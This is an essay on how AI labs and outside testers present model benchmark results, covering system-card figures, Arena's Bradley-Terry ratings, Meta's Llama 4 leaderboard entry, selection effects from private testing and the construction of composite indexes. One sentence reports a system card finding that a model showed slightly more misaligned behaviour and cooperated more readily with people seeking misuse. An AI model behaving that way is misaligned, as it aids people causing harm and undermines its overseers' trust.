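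The card also contains a figure that favours Anthropic. At high effort, two steps below the maximum, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its own maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task for almost the same score. A buyer who compared only token prices would have picked the wrong model for this kind of work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found that the gains over Opus 5.5 in the two documents' charts ranged from minimal to large. Opus 5.5 was still ahead on GDPval-AA, another test in which a judge assesses finished work. Franzen counted no losses to Opus 5.5 in the launch table, so this result probably appeared only in the system card.

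Another review, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes parts of the card that are unlikely to appear on a launch page. When experts used Mythos 5.2 in exercises on biological threats, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of its small variations on existing work. This is useful to buyers who want the model for research, and they could not have learned it from a table of percentages.

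Outside testers largely confirmed the main claim. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on the company's Intelligence Index, with 65 points, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and a median of 40. In the same tests, Fable 5.2 was the most expensive of 73 models, at $26.54 per task, and the second slowest, at 44 minutes. Those figures are for the maximum setting, and Anthropic's own FrontierCode results are a reason for customers to avoid it.

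Other tests gave a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite poor results in software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive". Anthropic's table used the older GPT-6 Astra, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the table was out of date within about two weeks. Kan and colleagues also chose which fields to include, leaving out some, such as government and real estate, to focus on work where the most advanced models would make the most difference. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave both leading models tasks from its own office, neither met the standard it expects of employees.

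Outside checks on these models have a weakness too, because Anthropic's safeguards can refuse test questions or pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes how several organisations reported that they could not fully test the earlier Fable 5 for this reason. On ProgramBench, the safeguards refused or redirected every question. Artificial Analysis labels its result for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback", so another model may have produced some of those answers too. Such a result is arguably the right measure for ordinary customers, whose questions go through the same safeguards, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what the underlying model can do.

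### The case for launch tables

Companies can fairly say that a table like Anthropic's leaves buyers better informed. It names the tests and gives exact figures, which outsiders can compare with their own results. It also includes the two tests on which Fable 5.2 was beaten. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first too, so a buyer who trusted the table's general message would have been roughly right. On the same page that advertises Fable, Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, which suggests that selling the more expensive model is not its only aim.

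An announcement also has limited room, so a company has to leave something out. It matters more whether the company makes the rest available, and Anthropic does for a lot of it. The company's figures for Mythos 5, as R&D World lists them, show it scoring slightly below the preceding model, Mythos Preview, on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (64.5% against 64.7%) and on a test of using ordinary computer programs (85.0% against 85.4%). In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour and cooperates somewhat more readily with people who want to misuse it.

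Anthropic also corrects its cards. In June 2026 it admitted that it had described a grading change to one of its tests, BenchCAD, but had not yet made that change when it ran the model for the published scores. The dated correction appears at the front of the Mythos 5 card (Anthropic, 2026).

Few buyers will read 264 pages, but they benefit if somebody else does. Franzen's launch-day article on Fable 5.2 includes the system card's cost figures and its warning that laboratories had used different tasks for one of the cybersecurity tests. Aleinikov and Mowshowitz published detailed accounts of the card within two days. This helps buyers only if the company puts the unflattering results in the card. Outsiders can repeat a public test, but they cannot know about an internal one that the company ran and left out of both documents.

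## Reading a public leaderboard when companies choose which version to enter

A leaderboard run by outsiders should be harder for a company to skew, since the company can't leave out the tests it lost or the rivals that beat it. But it can often choose which version of its model to enter. The best-documented case comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project, then became LMArena, and took its current name in January 2026.

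### How votes become a rating

Visitors can type any request, and they can vote for a tie instead of a winner. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would be simple, but it would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, which is a positive number, and assumes that

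P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the votes most likely. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. A's strength must be 1.5 times B's, and B's must be 3 times C's, so A's is 4.5 times C's. The predicted chance that A beats C is 4.5/5.5, or 82%, even if no one has compared the two directly.

To get ratings like those in chess, Arena puts the strengths on a logarithmic scale:

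rating = 400 × log₁₀ π + a constant

On this scale A leads B by 70 points and C by 261.

The prediction for A against C works only if a single strength describes each model on every kind of request. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, points out that if you beat someone at chess, and they beat a third person at both chess and tennis, you have still learned nothing about how well you play tennis. A model's rating therefore depends on what visitors ask, which changes over time. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Visitors also ask about some subjects more than others. One released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer.

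The rating measures how much Arena's visitors like a model's answers to their own questions. A company can't memorise questions that visitors haven't written yet. The rating is useful to anyone building a chatbot for the general public, but less obviously useful to a law firm.

### The Llama 4 launch

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, and the model appeared second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself because he had missed that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality".

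*Llama 4*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, called the results "fake" and criticized Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim. "Fake" is too strong, because visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers, and Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental. But the disclosure was easy to miss, even for a specialist who had read the announcement.

LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also promised to tighten its rules and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

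The Decoder warns against reading too much into the exact position, since many models' scores were nearly equal and even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The released model did better on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks, which makes it a respectable model but not the second-best chatbot.

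Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Meta denied this, and Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that an executive rejected the broader charge of manipulating scores. The denial about test sets, even if true, is irrelevant to the Arena result, because Arena has no fixed test set to train on. Meta could raise its rating there just by entering a version with a more likeable manner.

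In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and sidelined the whole department responsible. LeCun was leaving on poor terms to start a rival kind of AI company. He had also had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen the work firsthand. Still, his account fits what outsiders had already found on the leaderboard.

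Using different versions of a model for different benchmarks can mislead readers even when each score is genuine. Suppose one version scores 80% in mathematics and 1300 on Arena, and another scores 70% and 1417. If the company prints 80% and 1417 in the same column, it is reporting a pair of scores that neither version achieved.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Meta had many versions to choose from. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under code names, and Singh and colleagues tried to count these models. Their study combines records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find the hidden models, they also collected about 5,800 battles (pairs of answers) from the site in early 2025, along with the models' replies about their identity.

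"The Leaderboard Illusion" identifies 27 privately tested versions from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper found none from academic labs. A company could look at its private test results, release one version, and never publish the scores of the others.

Singh and colleagues describe this as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It says large companies tested more models because they made more.

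The practice was no secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described anonymous tests of unreleased models, and LMArena celebrated "300+ pre-release tests" on its blog in April 2025. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several versions, which suggests the old rules were unclear on this point. A small lab could have read the old rules and entered only one model, without realizing it was allowed to test several.

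### How much luck adds to the best of 27

Testing many versions raises the published score even if they are all equally good. Each version's rating includes some chance error, and the company picks the version whose error raised its rating the most.

The size of the error depends on the number of votes. If a model faces evenly matched opponents n times, and there are no ties, its share of the votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point of votes is worth about 7 rating points, so

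standard error of the rating ≈ 347/√n

This gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. For 27 equal versions with normally distributed errors, the chance that every error stays below t standard errors is Φ(t)²⁷, where Φ(t) is the chance for a single version. This probability is one half at t = 1.95, and the largest error averages about 2.0 standard errors.

The winning version's score will therefore be about 22 points too high if each version gets 1,000 votes, or about 13 points too high if each gets 3,000. Neither is a large difference in quality, but either can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

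Singh and colleagues checked this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small model made by Cohere, the AI company where most of them work. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena objects that the error ranges overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but the complaint still holds, because a company that tests both copies and publishes only the higher score gains four places on the leaderboard from that noise.

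The two sides disagree much more about how many points a company can gain this way. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and in another as showing about 50 points from 20. Both figures can't be right for the same set of models, because more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena replies that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that the spread determined the result. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

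The rough formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is believable as an estimate of luck alone. The 100-point figure is believable only if voters like some versions much more than others.

Fresh votes remove the luck. The chosen version got its flattering error from the votes that the company used to choose it, and nobody has selected the errors in later votes. If the site pools m old votes with n new ones,

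remaining excess = original excess × m/(m + n)

An excess of 13 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 8 after 2,000 new votes, and to just over 1 after 27,000. If the site counted only the new votes, the expected excess would drop to zero immediately.

LMArena promised in its reply that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. That is a sensible fix, but a company gets most of its publicity on launch day, before the fresh votes come in.

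### What fresh votes leave in place

Versions of a model are rarely equally good. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some of the company's internal tests. On the leaderboard they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

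Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of s, and chance adds an error with standard deviation e to each measured rating. The version with the highest measured rating will then be about 2√(s² + e²) points above the average version. A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. If s = 20 and e = 6.3, the lead is 42 points, and it will shrink to about 38 with fresh votes.

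LMArena sees those 38 points as a sign that the system is working. It writes, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model", and argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a model that voters do prefer. This is a good argument when the company sells the version that won and its customers want roughly what the voters want.

For Llama 4, another million votes would have made the experimental version's rating very precise, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version and would have learned nothing about it from that rating. Only a rule that the tested model must be the released model can fix this.

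Even when a company follows such a rule, voters may not notice a false statement on a subject they don't know, though they can judge tone and layout at a glance. A company with 27 versions might pick one that is more charming and slightly less accurate. If it then sold that same version, the rating would remain correct. Arena adjusts its ratings for some features of style, which reduces the reward for presentation but doesn't make voters better at catching errors.

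### Who gets the questions

Each private version also gives its maker more data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every question visitors send to that model. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received an estimated 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. These differences arose partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

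LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9% of battles, and that the study reached its low figure by leaving out models such as Llama. The low figure covers only fully open-source models. The study's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, which resolves most of the dispute.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, so that visitors get better answers. The site's statistical method corrects the ratings for this uneven exposure, but a lab whose model appears a tenth as often still collects far fewer of the visitors' questions.

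To test whether training on Arena questions helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the share of training examples from Arena. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
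|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly objects that the experiment can't show a 112% gain on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those of Arena's voters. But that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained specially on this kind of question, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

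A model could become much better at answering people's questions without scoring any higher on multiple-choice ones, so the flat MMLU scores are also limited evidence for Singh and colleagues' view that the gain didn't carry over to work outside Arena. The experiment does make it likely that Arena data helps a model with Arena-like questions, but it leaves open whether customers elsewhere would notice an improvement.

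Some of Arena's questions also repeat from month to month. In a sample of questions sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company that receives a large share of one month's questions has therefore already seen a few of the next month's.

### The interests on both sides

Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research lab. The other five came from universities and a non-profit institute. The study began after the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. The paper discloses all this and acknowledges that LMArena wasn't told about the identical copies. LMArena's reply disputes the study's interpretation more than its count of private versions.

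LMArena adds that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That count includes models that interpret images. Singh and colleagues count four private Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, all tested for their study. Cohere evidently had access to private testing by then, though it may have learned of the option late. Singh and colleagues say they found out that other companies were testing several versions only when they complained to the organisers in November 2024.

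Arena has commercial interests of its own, and they have grown since. In September 2025 it launched a paid service that evaluates models for AI companies and other businesses. It says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI (LMArena, 2026), and *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) adds Microsoft. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, its chief executive announced (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). That income depends on how much customers use the service and isn't recurring (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

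Arena therefore makes its money from companies it ranks, much like credit-rating agencies. The study predates the paid service, so it contains no evidence on whether paying customers get better treatment. Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, which lets outsiders check the calculation but not the votes it doesn't publish.

Arena sells detailed feedback from the same community whose votes decide the ranking. Even if Arena shows no favouritism and nobody breaks a rule, a customer can use that feedback to make a model that those voters like better.

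### What the current rules fix

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current rulebook, adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Arena gives the results to the company, which may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
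| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | Not adopted |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty and don't favour large companies | Partly adopted. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

The last item addresses one of the study's less noticed findings. The site had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions and old opponents. In the study's simulation, retiring one of four models while the questions changed was enough to alter the order of the rest.

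Arena now does more about lucky scores than it promised in 2025. It labels the score of any model it tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release, however many versions the company tried. It doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether votes from before the release stay in the rating. It also now requires only 1,000 votes to list a model, while LMArena in 2025 generally waited for 3,000 unless the ranking was clear sooner.

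Under the rule most relevant to Llama 4, a company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, already included this rule. The rule would have prevented Meta from keeping a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for a version it never released, but it does not stop a company from quoting a preliminary score in its own announcement. A buyer who sees an Arena rank in a launch post should check on Arena's site whether the model's full name matches the version on sale and whether the score is still preliminary.

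## Combining many scores into one index

Arena's rating depends on one kind of evidence, its visitors' votes. Other outside testers combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into an index. They have to decide which tests to use, how to put the scores on one scale, how much weight to give each test, what to do about missing scores, and when to replace a test that has become too easy. Each of these decisions can change which model comes first.

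### Five ways to change the winner

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a law test, while model B scores 70 and 68.

| How the tester combines the scores | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | 69 | A |
| Plain average, with law split into two tests | 63.3 | 68.7 | B |
| Geometric mean | 67.1 | 69.0 | B |
| Weights of 40% for coding and 60% for law | 66 | 68.8 | B |
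| Plain average, with a harder coding test | 47.5 | 54 | B |

In the second row, the law test is split into two, say contracts and tax, and each model gets the same score on both. Law now makes up two thirds of the average instead of half, although nobody has measured anything new.

The geometric mean of the two scores is the square root of their product. It favours even performance, which suits a buyer who needs both kinds of work, because being excellent at code doesn't help much with a contract. With a plain average, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

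In the last row, the tester has replaced the coding test with a harder one, on which A scores 45 and B scores 40. A is still better at coding, but its lead has shrunk from 20 points to 5 and no longer makes up for its lower score in law. Saturation also narrows the gaps between models, but gradually. As the top models all approach 100% on a test, it stops affecting their order, whatever its official weight.

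Missing scores can affect the ranking even more. Suppose model E scores 75 on the original coding test and nobody has run it on the law test. If the tester averages only the scores that exist, E comes first with 75. If the tester instead fills in the law score with 59, the average of A's and B's law scores, E gets 67 and comes last.

### Why a percentage point is not a unit of ability

An average counts a point on one test the same as a point on any other, even though the ability needed to earn a point depends on which questions the test's makers happened to write. If 30 of 100 mathematics problems can be solved with the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 30 points, while a model that makes a deeper advance might gain only two.

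*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, describes a tradeoff in writing a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test will pick up small differences between models near that level but miss differences between models well above or below it. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of models, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

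Epoch AI has estimated how far the units differ. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult on that scale, WeirdML (a set of machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a puzzle test).

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
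| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same improvement in capability raises a model's score by 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In a plain average of the two, ARC-AGI would have more than twice as much influence on the average for models at this level, even though the two tests are weighted equally.

A tester can put scores from different tests on a common scale by dividing each score by the spread of scores on that test. But the spread depends on which models are in the list, so adding a few weak models changes the scale for every model.

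### Using ranks instead of points

Ranking models avoids the problem of combining scores in different units. For each test, the tester counts how many other models a model beats, then adds up these wins across tests. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, has used a version of this method called the mean win rate.

Suppose an index ranks models by their total wins, counting one win for each rival a model beats on each test. Model A beats model B on two of three tests, so A leads by 2 wins to 1. Then the index adds two weak models, C and D. On each of the first two tests, both finish below A and B, so A beats three rivals and B beats two. On the third test, C and D finish below B but above A, so B beats three rivals and A beats none. B now leads by 7 wins to 6, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

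Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect such reversals to a famous result about elections. They treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

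- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- The rule works for any combination of rankings.

Counting wins breaks the third condition. A tester could meet that condition by comparing two models at a time and favouring whichever wins on more measures, but the results can then form a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such a circle in HELM's results for formal logic when they compared models on accuracy, speed and length of answer. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found circles in 51 of 57 subjects.

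They also found that adding a model caused reversals among the existing models in 44 of the 57. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Faster models are often less accurate, so an index made only of accuracy scores should have fewer of these problems.

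Real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so they can avoid the problem Arrow's theorem describes. If the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they stand from it in either direction, comparing the models two at a time gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings had this structure in all 57 subjects.

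### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem applies to ranks, but averages can be unstable too. To check how stable they are, Zhang and Hardt simulated scrambling part of a test's answer key. This pulls every model's score on that test towards the level of guessing. The models stay in the same order on the test, but the gaps between them shrink, so the test counts for less in the average, as if it had been given a smaller weight.

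They searched for the changes that would most disturb the overall ranking. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tests, these changes reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six very different tests, such changes reversed 54%. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed, the less stable its average was, with a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks they studied.

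This makes sense, since weights can't matter if all the tests agree. But one test would be enough in that case, so people have the most reason to want an index when the tests disagree, which is also when the index is least stable.

The 54% is a worst case in which a test could lose up to 99% of its influence. When no test lost more than half, the figure was 13%. Zhang and Hardt found that in more than half of the 11 rank-based benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking. But seven of the 11 had only 26 models, and the researchers looked at the top fifth, or about five models, where half the length of the ranking is two places.

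One clear advantage of ranks is that they are harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median model needed 22 under the rank-based mean win rate and 13 under the plain average. On MMLU's 57 subjects, the figures were 44.5 and 16.

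If a developer cheats on a hard test and raises a model's score from 20% to 100%, an average counts the full 80-point gain. Under the win rate, the model can gain no more than first place on that test. The calculation assumes that training on a test puts the model first on it and changes nothing else, which is too simple, but the gap between the two methods is large. A tester therefore has to choose between a plain average, which stays the same for existing models when new ones are added, and a win rate, which is harder to rig.

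### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1, the current one:

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase, business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office software (5%); GDP.pdf, long documents (5%) |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
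| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (10% for accuracy, 5% for not making things up); HLE-Diamond, academic questions (10%) |

Even with four equally weighted categories, the index depends on someone's judgment about what belongs in each. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, but models do its tasks by typing commands, as they do in Terminal-Bench. If it counted as coding instead, coding would make up 40% of the index rather than 25%, and science only 10%.

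Changing the category weights can move a model's total by several points. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large 4's total as 26.0 and calculates category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the total would be 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, the total would be 23.4.

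There is also a less obvious weight. AA-Briefcase produces a rating like those in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (rating − 500)/2000

A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1000, the same lead would add 1.5 points, and AA-Briefcase would have twice the influence even though its official weight would still be 15%.

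A rating of this kind can also shift when new models are added. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. Raschka warns that the rating on a model's page can later differ from the frozen one, so recalculating the total from that page may give a slightly different result.

### A year of revisions

Artificial Analysis revised the index repeatedly in 2026.

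| Version | Changes to the tests | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | Dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt | Four categories at 25% each |
| 4.1 (June) | Dropped IFBench. Replaced three tests with newer versions | Agents 34%, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24%, general 18% |
| 4.1.1 (August) | New graders for three tests, and an update to a fourth | None |
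| 4.2 (September) | Dropped GPQA Diamond. Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf | GDPval-AA cut from 20% to 10% |
| 4.3 (September) | Added AutomationBench-AA in place of a customer-service test. Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 | None |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 (September) | New judges and a new way to calculate ratings | None |
| 5.0 (October) | Dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam. Added FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond. Moved to CritPt v2 | Four categories at 25% each |
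| 5.0.1 (November) | Regraded CritPt v2 | None |

None of the ten tests in January's version remains in its original form. One of them, GDPval-AA, has models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations. VentureBeat called it the most significant addition in January. By June it had the largest weight of any test, but by October the index no longer included it.

In the first revision, Artificial Analysis changed the tests, which moved Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the scores under the old version as 73 for Gemini and 70 for Opus. Under version 4.0, Opus scored 49 and Gemini 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

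VentureBeat also reports the company's estimate that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeated runs of certain models. That interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tests, which had just changed the gap between these two models by four points.

The June revision produced another reversal lower in the ranking. In a copy of the leaderboard dated 7 June, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results for version 4.1, with DeepSeek at 44 and MiMo at 42. The copy doesn't give the models' reasoning settings, so part of the change could come from different settings. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from about 4 points to 10.

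In August, changes to the grading and to one test's software changed models' scores. Artificial Analysis reports that most models shifted by less than a point and that the leaders kept their places, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Claude Opus 5 had 61 points at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and 63 after the changes. When it launched, only two points separated first place from third.

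A new version also leaves older models without a score until somebody tests them again. When Raschka updated his gallery on 2 November, 87 of its models had pages on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0. A buyer who wants to know whether a new model improves on last year's may have only scores from different versions, which aren't comparable.

The company had good reasons for most of these changes. The best models had reached 73 on the old index, and scores on several of its tests no longer distinguished them. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench in June for the same reason. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that testers have the harder job, because AI companies know how to raise a score if they pay enough, but there is no known method for making a meaningful test at the limit of what models can do.

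Artificial Analysis also sells services to AI companies. In a brochure, it offers them "AI Launch Support", including "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". None of the revisions shows signs of favouring a customer, and the published weights let outsiders see what changed. Still, when a few points separate the leaders, the firm's choice of tests can decide which of its potential customers can advertise first place.

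### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index keeps the old tests and estimates how hard each one is. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the values of C, D and α together, so that the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The model's value of C, put on a convenient scale, is its index score.

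*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores. The dataset had 1,324, so more than 80% of the possible scores were missing. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method uses only the scores that exist and works out how the tests compare from models that have taken more than one test. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. A plain average of the available scores would put the second model 13 points ahead. In Epoch's formula, both scores correspond to a capability of about 150, so the models tie.

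Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores, adjusted for each benchmark's scale, fall between 10% and 90%. Scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

The approach works if the missing scores would have been similar to the available ones. If a company publishes only its best results, its model's estimated capability will be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and tries to limit it by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that a company can raise its model's index score by training it for the tests.

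Saturation is less of a problem for this index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions that the data still include old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, which no longer separate the leading models but still separate older ones. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can compare models released years apart. Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

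### How certain Epoch's numbers are

For each model Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions behind the calculation are right. These are Epoch AI's figures for three models that each set a record:

| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
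| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

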